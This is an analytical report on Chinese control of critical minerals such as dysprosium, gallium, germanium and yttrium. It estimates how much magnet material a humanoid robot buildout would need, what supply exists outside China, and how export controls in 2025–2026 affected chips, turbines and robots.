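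Binder gives another reason to think minerals won't matter much. In his automated economy, mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth little. If every mined material cost ten times as much, and nobody changed what they bought, total costs would rise by about 9%. Rare earths are a tiny part of that 1%. A robot maker in a boom would pay almost any price for a kilogram of dysprosium to avoid idling a factory.

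But this reasoning applies to a rise in price, and China can also refuse to sell. If half the necessary material is missing and there is no substitute, production falls by half, however little the material used to cost. The carmakers that stopped production in 2025 would have paid more for magnets. The cost share is a sensible measure for Binder's question, which is whether the world would run out of resources. For an embargo, it shows only how much money would be available for smuggling, recycling, redesign and new plants. That would be a great deal of money, but some of those remedies also take time.

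A shortage of minerals also does no harm while something else is in shorter supply. Binder expects the machine tools for building robots to be scarce early in the boom, and electricity supply to grow more slowly than robot production. Rhodium, despite its worries about magnets, calls energy supply and transmission the main constraint on new data centres outside China. If a data centre has to wait three years for a grid connection, a two-year shortage of optical fibre won't delay its opening. A cutoff would delay a factory only if Chinese materials were, or became, the scarcest thing it needed.

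In *The Burn and the Choke*, Alvin Camba (2026) argues that China's leverage declines with use. He compares China's rare earth controls with America's chip controls on five tests: how long the pressure lasts, how hard the product is to replace, how precisely the controls hit their target, whether using them strengthens or weakens them, and whether the country imposing them can afford to continue. He judges the American controls better on all five. In his account, China's power is greatest at the start of a cutoff. High prices then lead governments and investors to pay for mines and refineries that nobody would have built while Chinese supplies were cheap and reliable. Chip controls don't weaken in the same way because the technology keeps improving, so a country that catches up with last year's chips is still behind.

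Camba's argument about precision is doubtful. He says a ban would hurt China's own manufacturers by raising prices at home, and notes that the Chinese price of NdPr oxide rose by about 40% in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments. But NdPr needed no export licence. Dysprosium and terbium did, and the controls seem to have kept them much cheaper inside China than outside, the opposite of what Camba predicts.

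Camba expects the new projects to blunt China's advantage considerably if they reach their planned capacity by the early 2030s. That would be fairly quick by the standards of trade policy, but if an industrial explosion began in 2028, industrial output would double several times before the new capacity was ready. Camba thinks investment can move much faster under extreme pressure, citing America's synthetic rubber programme in the Second World War and the development of Covid vaccines in 2020, but admits that dysprosium and terbium will take longer than the light rare earths.

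Others share Camba's view that China has overplayed its hand. The controls have "backfired", according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. CSIS counts $7.3 billion that the Trump administration has committed to rare earth supply. In a July 2026 interview with the trade site MINING.COM, *China's rare earth clampdown backfired*, Gracelin Baskaran, who runs CSIS's critical minerals programme, said that China has leverage now, "but that leverage will only go down". She doesn't think the United States and its allies need to replace China completely to succeed. In her view, if China's share of heavy rare earth separation fell from about 90% to about half, future restrictions would do far less damage.

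*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, an economic study of China's 2010 limits on rare earth exports, finds that such restrictions can push foreign manufacturers to develop new technology. The response may be strong enough to leave the targeted industries better off than before.

Yet Japan's experience suggests that a country can use its leverage without losing it. Japan has spent some 15 years paying for mines and refineries abroad, but it is still the largest importer of Chinese magnets, according to Baskaran, and Sanderson notes that it still relies on China for refined dysprosium and terbium. This is probably because China started selling again. By Sanderson's figures, the price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in early 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, but it later fell, and new suppliers had to compete with cheap Chinese material. A short cutoff may therefore weaken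 China's leverage only a little, while a long one would weaken it much more, which gives China a reason to stop early. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* uses game theory to explain why China may prefer temporary restrictions.

### China would trade the leverage for concessions

The idea that a government can turn trade into power over its partners is old. Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, gave it a classic treatment in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He wanted to explain how Germany had gained so much power over the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe during the 1930s.

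Hirschman distinguished two effects of trade on power. The supply effect is the direct benefit of importing goods that a country needs for industry or war. The influence effect comes from a country's ability to stop trading. A partner that would suffer badly from a break has a reason to keep that country happy. The amount of influence depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how long and painful the search for other buyers or sellers would be. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

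A Chinese cutoff meant to delay the United States would remove the supply effect of American imports, while a threat meant to win a concession relies on the influence effect.

On minerals alone, the relationship strongly favors China, because the foreign production at risk is worth hundreds of times what China earns from the restricted exports. But Hirschman's comparison covers all the trade between two countries, and the United States can retaliate in other areas of trade. In April 2025 China had the weaker position on tariffs because it sold more to the United States than it bought, so it could match each American tariff increase exactly and still suffer more. The analyst Cory Combs (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission, explained the April rare earth controls as a way to compensate for this weakness.

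Modern supply chains run through many countries, which Hirschman's pairs of trading partners don't capture well. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (*International Security*, 2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observed that global networks often come to depend on a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut someone out of it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT records to track terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

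China's licensing system has both effects, because applicants have to reveal who will use the goods. Sanderson reports that German carmakers had to promise in a letter, for each batch of magnets, not to use them for military purposes. He thinks the applications have given China a view of Western supply chains that Western companies lack.

Refining is a weaker kind of hub than a payments network, though. A bank stays in SWIFT because the other banks are there, and a rival network with few members is nearly useless. Dysprosium oxide from Malaysia is as useful as dysprosium oxide from China if it is equally pure, whoever else buys it. Rhodium does identify a similar tie to China. Chinese factories use more than half of the world's magnet rare earths, so a new refinery elsewhere is far from most of its possible customers. That makes investors reluctant to leave the Chinese system, but government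 subsidies can overcome their reluctance.

The argument for concessions also depends on each side having something the other wants soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares China's position to an upstream dam that threatens the flow of materials to industries downstream. The United States controls access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment at the other end of the supply chain. If each government can hurt the other within months, and each would lose a lot from a complete break, both have reason to threaten, restrict some trade and then settle. The argument is stronger if both fear such a break.

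Events in 2025 fit this account quite well. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* noted in August that once rare earths were flowing again, Trump lifted controls on some Nvidia chips and delayed a large tariff increase. In the autumn, China's broader controls helped it secure a pause in the American rule that extended export restrictions to companies' subsidiaries. Camba grants this, despite his low opinion of China's long-term position. CSIS goes further, concluding that Chinese rare earth controls have repeatedly restrained the United States from using its own economic tools. We can't be sure how much minerals contributed to any of these decisions, since Trump had other reasons to want a deal. Sanderson says only that the controls "probably" influenced the tariff cuts.

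Several institutes describe much the same pattern. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China’s Mineral Export Restrictions* (2025) attributes China's 2023 and 2024 export controls mainly to American chip restrictions, and its 2025 controls mainly to the tariff war. *China’s Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that China carefully adjusts the flow of rare earths to apply pressure without doing anything irreversible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China’s Rare Earths Chokehold* describes a cycle in which China introduces licences, Americans panic, both sides probably make concessions, and access returns before much harm is done.

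Access doesn't always return in full. According to Chinese customs data in the CSIS report, China exported 17 tons of yttrium, which also needs a licence, to the United States from April to December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the restrictions. In February 2026, well into the truce, it exported 20 tons, compared with more than 66 in January 2025. China can apparently keep to a truce in general and still leave particular American industries short, which looks more like slow pressure than a completed bargain.

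The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington warned that if the United States weakened its export controls in return for minerals, China would have more reason to escalate in future. IFP also lists aims China may have beyond bargaining, including damaging American technological capabilities and strengthening its own hold on the industries that use rare earths. If China wanted those things for their own sake, the United States couldn't get its supplies back just by making the concessions China asked for.

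A more basic difficulty is that the governments of 2025 expected to keep trading with each other for decades, and in an industrial explosion they might not. If American leaders thought the next three years would decide which country was dominant, they would be reluctant to trade advanced chips for magnets, because the chips might help China win. Chinese leaders who thought the same would worry less about losing customers in 2035. So the evidence for bargaining is good for ordinary times, but it is a weak guide to what China would do when delaying the United States mattered most.

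### The questions that divide them

These views are partly compatible. China could win concessions this year, lose some of its leverage by 2032, and still be able to delay a rival in the years between. The views differ mainly on five questions.

1. **How much material does the buildout need?** If non-Chinese plants could supply the robots, chip factories and power equipment that matter most, a cutoff would cause little delay and a threat would win little. Alden estimates that ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 12% of today's heavy rare earth supply. That is modest for the world as a whole but potentially a great deal for countries outside China.

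2. **How fast can other countries copy the plants?** What matters is construction time relative to the doubling time of output. The answer also differs between steps, since a country may be able to build a magnet plant well before it can get enough dysprosium to run it.

3. **How far can users adapt?** Gholz and Hughes put great weight on this. Stocks, recycling, redesign and purchases through third countries could keep a robot programme going until new plants opened.

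4. **What would retaliation cost China?** If a long cutoff would lose China chips or markets that it badly needs, it will probably settle. Writers disagree about how long the United States will have that protection. Camba expects chip controls to outlast rare earth controls. An analysis published by UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, claims the reverse: that American chokepoints built on high technology are proving fragile, while Chinese ones built on "grubby industrial processes" are lasting.

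5. **Does fast growth help China or its rival?** Faster growth makes every month of delay more expensive and raises demand for minerals before new refineries are ready. But the same AI that drives the growth might find substitutes for dysprosium or design and help build a separation plant in a fraction of the usual time. If the shortage shrinks faster than the doubling time does, China's power to delay its rival falls. If refineries turn out to be one of the last things AI can speed up, that power grows.

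## How much magnet material a robot buildout needs

China can slow a rival's robot production only if the robots need more magnet material than the rival can get elsewhere. The most detailed public estimate of that need, by Alden, is that the world could build several million humanoid robots a year without much strain on its rare earth supply. It also finds that countries outside China would run short of dysprosium at roughly one million robots a year if they relied only on what they now refine themselves.

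### From one robot to ten million

A humanoid robot has a motor at nearly every joint, and published estimates put the total mass of NdFeB magnets in those motors at 2 to 4.5 kg per robot. To calculate the rare earths this requires, Alden needs to know how much heat the magnets must withstand. The trade grades magnets by heat resistance, from N (standard) through M, H, SH, UH and EH to AH (the most heat-resistant), and higher grades contain more dysprosium or terbium.

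Robot makers don't disclose which magnet grades they use. Alden assumes an even mix of H magnets, which work at up to 120°C, and SH magnets, which work at up to 150°C. The assumption is based on one line of motors sold for robot joints, in which the copper coil can reach 155°C and the magnets stay cooler than the coil.

According to a 2022 US Department of Energy report, a kilogram of H magnet needs 28 g of dysprosium and 272 g of NdPr, while a kilogram of SH needs 42 g and 258 g. Alden halves the dysprosium and makes up the weight with NdPr, because grain-boundary diffusion lets magnet makers reach the same grade with much less dysprosium. The average of the two grades is then 17.5 g of dysprosium and about 283 g of NdPr per kilogram of magnet. A robot with 2 to 4.5 kg of magnet therefore contains 35 to 79 g of dysprosium and 0.57 to 1.3 kg of NdPr, or 57 g and 0.92 kg in the middle of the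 range.

One gram of terbium can replace 2.5 g of dysprosium, so analysts combine the two as dysprosium-equivalent, the weight of dysprosium plus 2.5 times the weight of terbium. The world sold 4,700 tonnes of these heavy rare earths in 2024, measured in dysprosium-equivalent. Ten million robots would need 570 tonnes, or about 12% of that. They would also need about 9,200 tonnes of NdPr, roughly a tenth of the 87,000 tonnes sold that year. Alden's totals are consistent with the IEA's *Rare earth elements*, which puts all rare earth consumption in 2024 at 194,000 tonnes, about half of it magnet elements.

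Electric cars already use far more heavy rare earth than robots will for some time. The average electric car contains only 1.4 kg of magnet, but its motor runs hot and needs EH or AH grades, so one car uses as much heavy rare earth as 1.2 robots. The 21 million electric cars sold in 2025 used about 1,470 tonnes of dysprosium-equivalent, enough for 26 million humanoids.

The estimate of magnet weight per robot is probably about right. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives 2 to 4 kg, and Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March* forecasts about 4 kg for an advanced robot. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 1.3 kg of NdPr per robot, cited in Value the Markets' *Are Humanoids the Next Rare Earth Demand Shock?*, is at the top of Alden's range. These analysts may be drawing on one another's figures,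 so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent measurements would be.

The weight of magnets in each robot may also rise. Adamas Intelligence's *What Boston Dynamics’ Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand* reports 30 to 40 powered joints in the average humanoid and 56 in the newest Atlas robot. The firm expects designs to approach the 78 joints it counts in a human body. But many of the extra joints will be in the hands, where the motors are small. Alden thinks hands hold only a modest share of a robot's magnet weight, so doubling the number of joints should increase that weight by much less than 100%.

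### How many robots people expect

Forecasts of robot numbers vary far more than estimates of magnet weight per robot. Goldman Sachs forecasts 1.4 million humanoids a year in 2035 in its base case and 700,000 in its pessimistic case, while the Bank of America Institute projects 10 million. Elon Musk has predicted 10 billion humanoids by 2040, which would mean building nearly a billion a year through the 2030s. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that Musk's robots would take 186 times the world's current annual output of NdFeB magnets.

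Actual production is tiny by comparison. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but they warn against extrapolating that trend because most buyers so far want robots for research or publicity. Tesla, which set some of the boldest targets, was still installing its first production lines in July 2026 and gave investors no unit figure, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

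Denain and Rivière's own range is more useful for thinking about an industrial explosion. They suppose that robots suddenly become good enough at the end of 2027 to do most manual work, so that demand is nearly unlimited. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so an industrial explosion could go faster.

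### The same sum without China

Alden puts non-Chinese refining of NdPr at about 7,800 tonnes a year, enough for some 8.5 million robots if robots used all of it. Mines outside China and Myanmar produce about twice that amount of NdPr, so the limit on light rare earths is refining.

Heavy rare earths are much scarcer. According to Lynas Rare Earths' *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), the Australian company is the only commercial producer of both light and heavy rare earth oxides outside China. Its plant in Malaysia made 62 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium in the year to June 2026 (9, 26, 8 and 19 tonnes in successive quarters).

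At 57 g a robot, 100 tonnes of dysprosium-equivalent is enough for about 1.75 million robots. Lynas's 62 tonnes is oxide, about an eighth of it oxygen by weight, so it contains about 54 tonnes of metal. Lynas reports dysprosium and terbium as a single total. If the metal were all dysprosium, it would be enough for 950,000 robots. If terbium made up the same share as in world supply, the metal would be equivalent to about 72 tonnes of dysprosium, enough for 1.3 million robots.

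| Humanoids a year | Where the number comes from | Heavy rare earths needed (dysprosium-equivalent) | Share of 2024 world supply | Compared with Lynas's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Output in 2025, Denain and Rivière | 0.9 tonnes | 0.02% | Under 2% |
| 1.4 million | Goldman Sachs base case for 2035 | 80 tonnes | 1.7% | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| 3 million | Top of the "clearly achievable" range for 2030, Denain and Rivière | 171 tonnes | 3.6% | 2.4 to 3.2 times |
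| 10 million | Bank of America Institute for 2035 | 570 tonnes | 12% | 8 to 11 times |
| 1 billion | Musk, average for the 2030s | 57,000 tonnes | 12 times | 800 to 1,050 times |

These figures make the cut-off country's position look better than it is, for two reasons. Magnet makers lose some material when they cut and grind magnets to shape, so a refinery has to supply more than 57 g for each robot. Robot makers would also have to compete with other buyers of heat-resistant magnets. About a million electric cars would use up Lynas's whole output.

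However, if a government gave robot makers priority, each electric car that the country's factories didn't build, or built with another kind of motor, would free enough dysprosium for a robot. A cutoff would then hurt carmakers much more than robot makers for the first few hundred thousand robots a year.

The supply outside China should also grow. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025) reported that the American company's new plant would make about 200 tons of dysprosium and terbium a year, enough for another 3 to 4 million robots if counted in the same way as Lynas's output. The company had planned to start by mid-2026, but in November it was still only expecting to start commercial-scale production, according to *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). The Australian company Iluka has made its first commercial-scale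 dysprosium and terbium metal, according to International Business Times' *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones* (2026). But its refinery is only 65% complete, so it presumably bought the oxide and hasn't yet added to the supply.

If MP Materials reaches full output by 2030 and Lynas maintains its own, together they would supply about 230 to 300 tonnes of dysprosium-equivalent. If the world were building 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by then, and countries outside China were building half of them, those countries would need 140 to 285 tonnes. The supply would just about cover this, but at the upper end of demand it would leave little or nothing for cars, wind turbines or weapons. If robot output then doubled again, supply would fall well short.

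Robot makers also need someone to turn the refined metal into magnets. If each robot contains 3 to 4 kg of magnets, Adamas's figure of 186 years' output for 10 billion robots implies that the world makes very roughly 160,000 to 215,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets a year. China makes 94% of sintered magnets, so the rest of the world may make 10,000 to 13,000 tonnes a year, enough for 3 or 4 million robots. So heavy rare earths run short first, then magnet-making capacity, then NdPr. That order could change as new plants open, since a country might secure its dysprosium and still lack the factories to use it.

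### How much depends on the grade

The assumed heat grade is the weakest part of Alden's estimate. Alden acknowledges that shifting the average by one grade would change the amount of heavy rare earth by as much as 50%. The estimate also depends on the weight of magnet and on the assumption that magnet makers halve the dysprosium.

| Assumption | Heavy rare earth per robot | Robots from 100 tonnes | Robots from Lynas's output |
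|---|---|---|---|
| One grade lower | 28 g | 3.5 million | 1.9 to 2.5 million |
| Lightest magnets (2 kg) | 35 g | 2.9 million | 1.5 to 2.1 million |
| Alden's midpoint | 57 g | 1.75 million | 0.95 to 1.3 million |
| Heaviest magnets (4.5 kg) | 79 g | 1.3 million | 0.7 to 0.9 million |
| One grade higher | 85 g | 1.2 million | 0.6 to 0.8 million |
| Midpoint without halving the dysprosium | 114 g | 0.9 million | 0.5 to 0.6 million |

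The last row matters because the IEA lists grain-boundary diffusion equipment among the machinery that is hard to buy outside China. A country cut off from Chinese supplies might therefore have to make magnets the older way, which uses twice as much dysprosium, while dysprosium is scarce.

There is some evidence that real robots need heavy rare earths. The patent analytics company Patsnap notes that Musk told investors in spring 2025 that China's magnet controls were limiting production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. The April 2025 rule covered NdFeB magnets only if they contained dysprosium or terbium, so Optimus probably used such magnets. This isn't conclusive, because customs officers could also hold up magnets that needed no licence, and it doesn't show how much dysprosium or terbium a robot would need.

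Robots built outside China may need less magnet material than the midpoint. Alden explains that Western designs tend to use high gear ratios, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, so their magnet weight is at the lower end of the range. Chinese designs more often use large motors with little gearing, which makes sense for companies that can buy magnets cheaply and want to avoid expensive gears. Ferrite motors, which contain no rare earths, could reduce the need further in the larger joints.

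### Whether other parts would run out first

To find out which parts would run out first as robot production grew, Denain and Rivière divided world output of each major robot component by the number in one robot. The result is the most robots the world could make if every existing supplier sold only to robot makers.

Most components wouldn't limit a robot buildout. Manufacturers make so many cameras, batteries, bearings and motion sensors that robot makers could multiply their output many times without running short. Current production of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million humanoids a year, and current production of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million.

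Precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that trade speed for turning force, set the tightest limit on production. Factories make about 3 million suitable planetary reducers and 2 million suitable cycloidal reducers a year. The robot in the study uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, still about 30 times the 2025 output. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, because the factories need no clean rooms and work to tolerances of micrometres, far looser than in chipmaking.

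The study's component tables list servo motors but not the magnets inside them, so a ceiling based on today's motor output assumes that China keeps supplying magnets to motor makers. By the same method, the heavy rare earths sold in 2024 would be enough for about 82 million humanoids a year, and the NdPr for about 95 million, so magnets would not be among the tightest constraints in a study of world production. Outside China, though, dysprosium sets a limit of around a million robots, which is below the worldwide ceilings for servo motors and torque sensors and only about twice the ceiling for reducers.

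A cutoff today would therefore probably not be what limits robot production. Half a million humanoids would need 28 tonnes of dysprosium-equivalent, about half of what Lynas makes. Dysprosium would become the tighter limit if reducer makers raised their output to about two to two and a half times today's level and refiners outside China did not also expand.

Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. A company building on a new site in Ohio therefore has two years to find magnets before it needs them in large numbers. Retooling an existing car plant takes only six to ten months, so a government in a hurry would do that first and have less time to find magnets.

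Motor and reducer makers are less concentrated in China than magnet makers. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* names Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco, both Japanese, among the few established suppliers of precision gears. The German company Schaeffler has agreed to supply more than half of the joint actuators (motor and gears in one unit) for the London robot maker Humanoid until 2031. 1X says in *NEO Factory* that it makes its own motors in California. Motors assembled in Germany or California are still exposed to a cutoff because they need magnets, and the magnets or their dysprosium usually come from China.

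Alden and a colleague have argued that reducers, a type of precision gear, do not hold back Western robot makers. This seems to conflict with the Epoch AI study, in which Denain and Rivière consider reducers the scarcest component. The difference may be partly that Alden is asking about the West, where the Japanese suppliers sell, while Denain and Rivière count what the whole world would need. Reducers and magnets are partly substitutes. A robot maker short of magnets can use smaller motors with higher gearing, but then it needs more reducers. Chinese makers can reduce their need for gears by using bigger magnets, and a magnet cutoff would deny their rivals that choice.

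### Robot arms and drones

Humanoids are a small part of robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that in 2025 manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Arms are a mature product, and their output doubles about every eight years. If each arm contained as much heavy rare earth as a humanoid, which is only a guess, the arms made in 2025 would have needed about 32 tonnes.

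Each drone contains much less magnet material than a humanoid, but drone production can grow quickly because it doesn't need large purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand. If a small drone carried 50 g of magnet, which is also a guess, 150 million drones would use the same amount of magnet material as 2.3 million humanoids. Drones might need little or no dysprosium if their motors stay cool. They would then compete with humanoids more for NdPr and magnet-making capacity than for heavy rare earths.

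### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is the amount of dysprosium and terbium in a working robot's magnets. An engineer could find it by taking apart a few leading models, weighing the magnets from each joint and testing their composition. Temperature records from a full shift of lifting and carrying would show whether the robots need such heat-resistant grades or whether their designers have been cautious.

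Manufacturers already know most of this and have little reason to publish it. When Pangoo Power and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute presented a new motor in June 2026, they gave its speed, power and torque but no magnet grade or heavy rare earth content, as Adamas Intelligence's *First US humanoid pure play IPO* pointed out. European law may force some disclosure. The Next Web reports that from 2028 magnets above 0.2 kg will need a label and a digital record, under rules that explicitly cover industrial robots. The record would help if it gave the magnet's composition and if the threshold applied to the whole machine, because the magnets in a single joint average only about 80 g.

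Analysts need separate figures for dysprosium and terbium output from Lynas and MP Materials, and an estimate of how much carmakers and defence companies have already reserved. If a typical humanoid needs 20 g of dysprosium-equivalent or less, Lynas's present output would cover about 3 million robots a year, and MP Materials' planned output would raise that to more than 10 million. If a typical robot needs over 100 g, Lynas's present output would cover fewer than 750,000 a year.

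## What gallium, germanium, yttrium and graphite hold up in chips and energy

Besides motors, a robot fleet needs chips in data centres to run the AI that directs it, power stations to supply those data centres, and a battery in each robot. China refines materials for all of these, in very different amounts. The world produces at most a few hundred tonnes of germanium a year, and well over a million tonnes of graphite. A lens maker could store a year's supply of germanium in one room, but a battery factory would need several warehouses for a year's supply of graphite.

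### Gallium

Alumina refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda, which also dissolves the trace of gallium in the ore. The refinery reuses the solution many times, so gallium builds up in it until it is profitable to extract. Another plant must then purify this low-purity gallium before chipmakers can use it. Outside China, only one or two companies supply the specialised equipment for purification, according to the IEA.

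Schnebele estimates that China can produce 1,600 tonnes of primary gallium a year, nearly twice its 2025 output. China could therefore oversupply the market as easily as it could restrict supply.

Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride are the two main compound semiconductors that contain gallium. Gallium arsenide amplifies radio signals in phones and produces the light in many small lasers, while gallium nitride withstands the higher voltages in radar and power supplies. Integrated circuits account for 73% of the gallium that American companies consume, and lasers, LEDs and other optical devices account for 26%.

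The 19 tonnes of gallium that those companies reported using in 2025 understates American dependence, because it leaves out the gallium in imported wafers. The United States imported about 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers that year. Gallium makes up nearly half their weight, so they contained roughly another 50 tonnes. The total of about 70 tonnes is less than the 100 tonnes a year of idle capacity outside China, but other countries would want some of that capacity too.

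American gallium imports more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes, even though China banned gallium exports to the United States until November. The average price rose by about 30%. Kumar (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, concludes that the United States successfully switched to Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers. That seems too generous, because Germany stopped making primary gallium in 2016, Schnebele doesn't list Canada as a primary producer, and Japan makes only 3 tonnes a year. Most of the imports were probably Chinese gallium that other countries had purified or resold, plus some recycled scrap. The ban failed because it applied to only one country, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if China stopped selling to everyone.

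In that case American users would have about nine weeks' supply, judging by the 3.4 tonnes they held at the end of 2025. Some could switch materials, since silicon amplifiers compete with gallium arsenide in mid-range phones and indium phosphide can replace it in certain lasers. Schnebele finds no effective substitute in many military applications, but armed forces would outbid almost anyone for a few tonnes of metal. Makers of civilian radio chips and LEDs would probably have to stop first.

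### Germanium

Refiners leach germanium from zinc-smelting residues or coal ash, precipitate a concentrate, treat it with chlorine and distil it. Tolcin explains that the first usable product is germanium tetrachloride, which fibre makers buy. Further steps turn this liquid into oxide, then metal, then single crystals for lenses and solar cells. A country that wanted only to protect its fibre industry could therefore build the distillation plant and skip the crystal growing.

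Tolcin puts world germanium output in 2023 at between 100 and 200 tonnes. Two Chinese companies, Yunnan Chihong and Yunnan Lincang Xinyuan, together reported about 114 tonnes that year, so the true figure can hardly be near the bottom of that range. S&P Global puts demand in 2025 at 343 tonnes, far above the top of the range, and recycling explains only part of the gap.

Outside China, the Canadian company Teck refines germanium in British Columbia from zinc concentrate it mines in Alaska. Umicore makes it in Belgium, mostly from recycled material. Two Russian companies say they can each produce about 20 tonnes a year.

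Fibre makers add germanium to the glass core to raise its refractive index, which keeps light from leaking out. According to the IEA, germanium has few alternatives in high-performance fibre. Other users have more choice. Makers of thermal cameras can replace some germanium lenses with chalcogenide glass, and plastics companies that use germanium as a catalyst can switch to titanium or antimony, though China also restricts antimony.

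China's exports of germanium metal fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025, according to Tolcin. American imports of the metal dropped by two thirds in 2025, to about 7 tonnes. Imports of germanium oxide rose by 6 tonnes, offsetting less than half of that drop. The European price of the metal averaged $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 and reached $5,380 in October 2025.

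These numbers mostly concern lenses, satellites and detectors. For fibre, the important trade is in germanium tetrachloride, which American customs officers record together with other chlorides, so Tolcin can't say how much the United States imports or from where. Fibre depends on germanium, but it is much less clear how far American fibre depends on Chinese germanium. Kumar's finding that the United States coped through diversification, recycling and a little domestic production may well be right for fibre. A length of fibre also contains very little germanium, so fibre makers could pay more for it than most other buyers, and lens makers and plastics companies would run short first.

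### Yttrium

Yttrium is a rare earth, but magnet makers use little of it. It comes from the same clays as dysprosium and needs the same kind of separation plant. Johnston (2026), in *Yttrium*, estimates that the ores mined in 2025 contained 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of yttrium oxide, most of it from China and a significant part from Myanmar. The United States has no fully commercial plant that can separate it.

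Yttrium's largest markets are ceramics and phosphors. Turbine makers need it for zirconia, a ceramic they spray onto blades as insulation so that the surrounding gas can be hotter than the metal could stand. Pure zirconia cracks because its crystal structure changes as it heats and cools. Adding about 7 or 8% yttrium oxide prevents this. Calcium or magnesium oxide can do the same job, but Johnston says the result is generally less tough.

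Chipmakers need yttrium to protect the machines that etch wafers. These machines cut patterns with plasma, which also eats into their own parts, and a flake from a worn part can ruin a chip. Toolmakers coat those parts with yttrium oxide or similar compounds, which resist the plasma. The coating wears away, so a chip plant keeps needing yttrium after it has installed its machines.

### The yttrium shortage of 2025 and 2026

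Yttrium prices outside China rose 4,400% between January and November 2025, the year China began licensing yttrium exports, according to Kearney and Jackson in *GE Vernova working with US government to boost stocks of yttrium*. An industry source rated the severity of the shortage "9 out of 10" in *A new rare earth crisis is brewing as yttrium shortages spread*, a Reuters report published by DZRH. In the same report, Richard Thurston, who runs Great Lakes Semiconductor, expected slower production, higher costs and less efficient equipment, with the worst problems at the larger producers, but no immediate shutdowns.

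Coating makers were the first companies to halt some production. Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026) reports that two suppliers were turning away some customers by February 2026. 王 (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that draws on Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. Two North American coating companies had paused part of their production. One kept its remaining stock for engine makers and other large customers and refused orders from small and foreign ones. The other stopped selling some products that contain yttrium oxide.

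The trade truce didn't end the yttrium shortage. China shipped about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026, none in May or June, and some again in July. Even exporters with a licence hesitated to ship yttrium, 王 reports, because they feared a customer might resell it to a user China had restricted. By September yttrium was high on the agenda for a meeting between Xi and Trump, according to Reuters' *How obscure yttrium became a global flashpoint* (2026).

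China sold Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. Japanese buyers turned to South Korea, the United States and others, but total imports still fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. In November yttrium oxide cost about $1,150 a kilogram in Europe and $9 in China, a gap of about 125 times. The price gaps for dysprosium and gallium had also widened, to about 20 times and 12 times respectively.

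Even at that price, yttrium is a small expense for a turbine maker. A kilogram of coating powder contains about 80 grams of yttrium oxide, which would cost $92 in Europe and 73 cents in China. The European price is so high because very little is for sale. Ramón Barúa, chief executive of the mining company Aclara, thinks the yttrium still trading outside China may be left over from before the controls.

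The shortage has had much less visible effect on the companies that buy coated parts. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said in late 2025 that its gas turbine business had no problems. In December GE Vernova, another large turbine maker, said it had enough yttrium to last into 2026. It was also considering alternative materials, according to Evertiq's *GE Vernova boosts yttrium reserves as rare-earth pressure intensifies* (2025). In November 2026 the Japanese memory chip maker Kioxia and the engine parts maker IHI both told the press that their production was unaffected.

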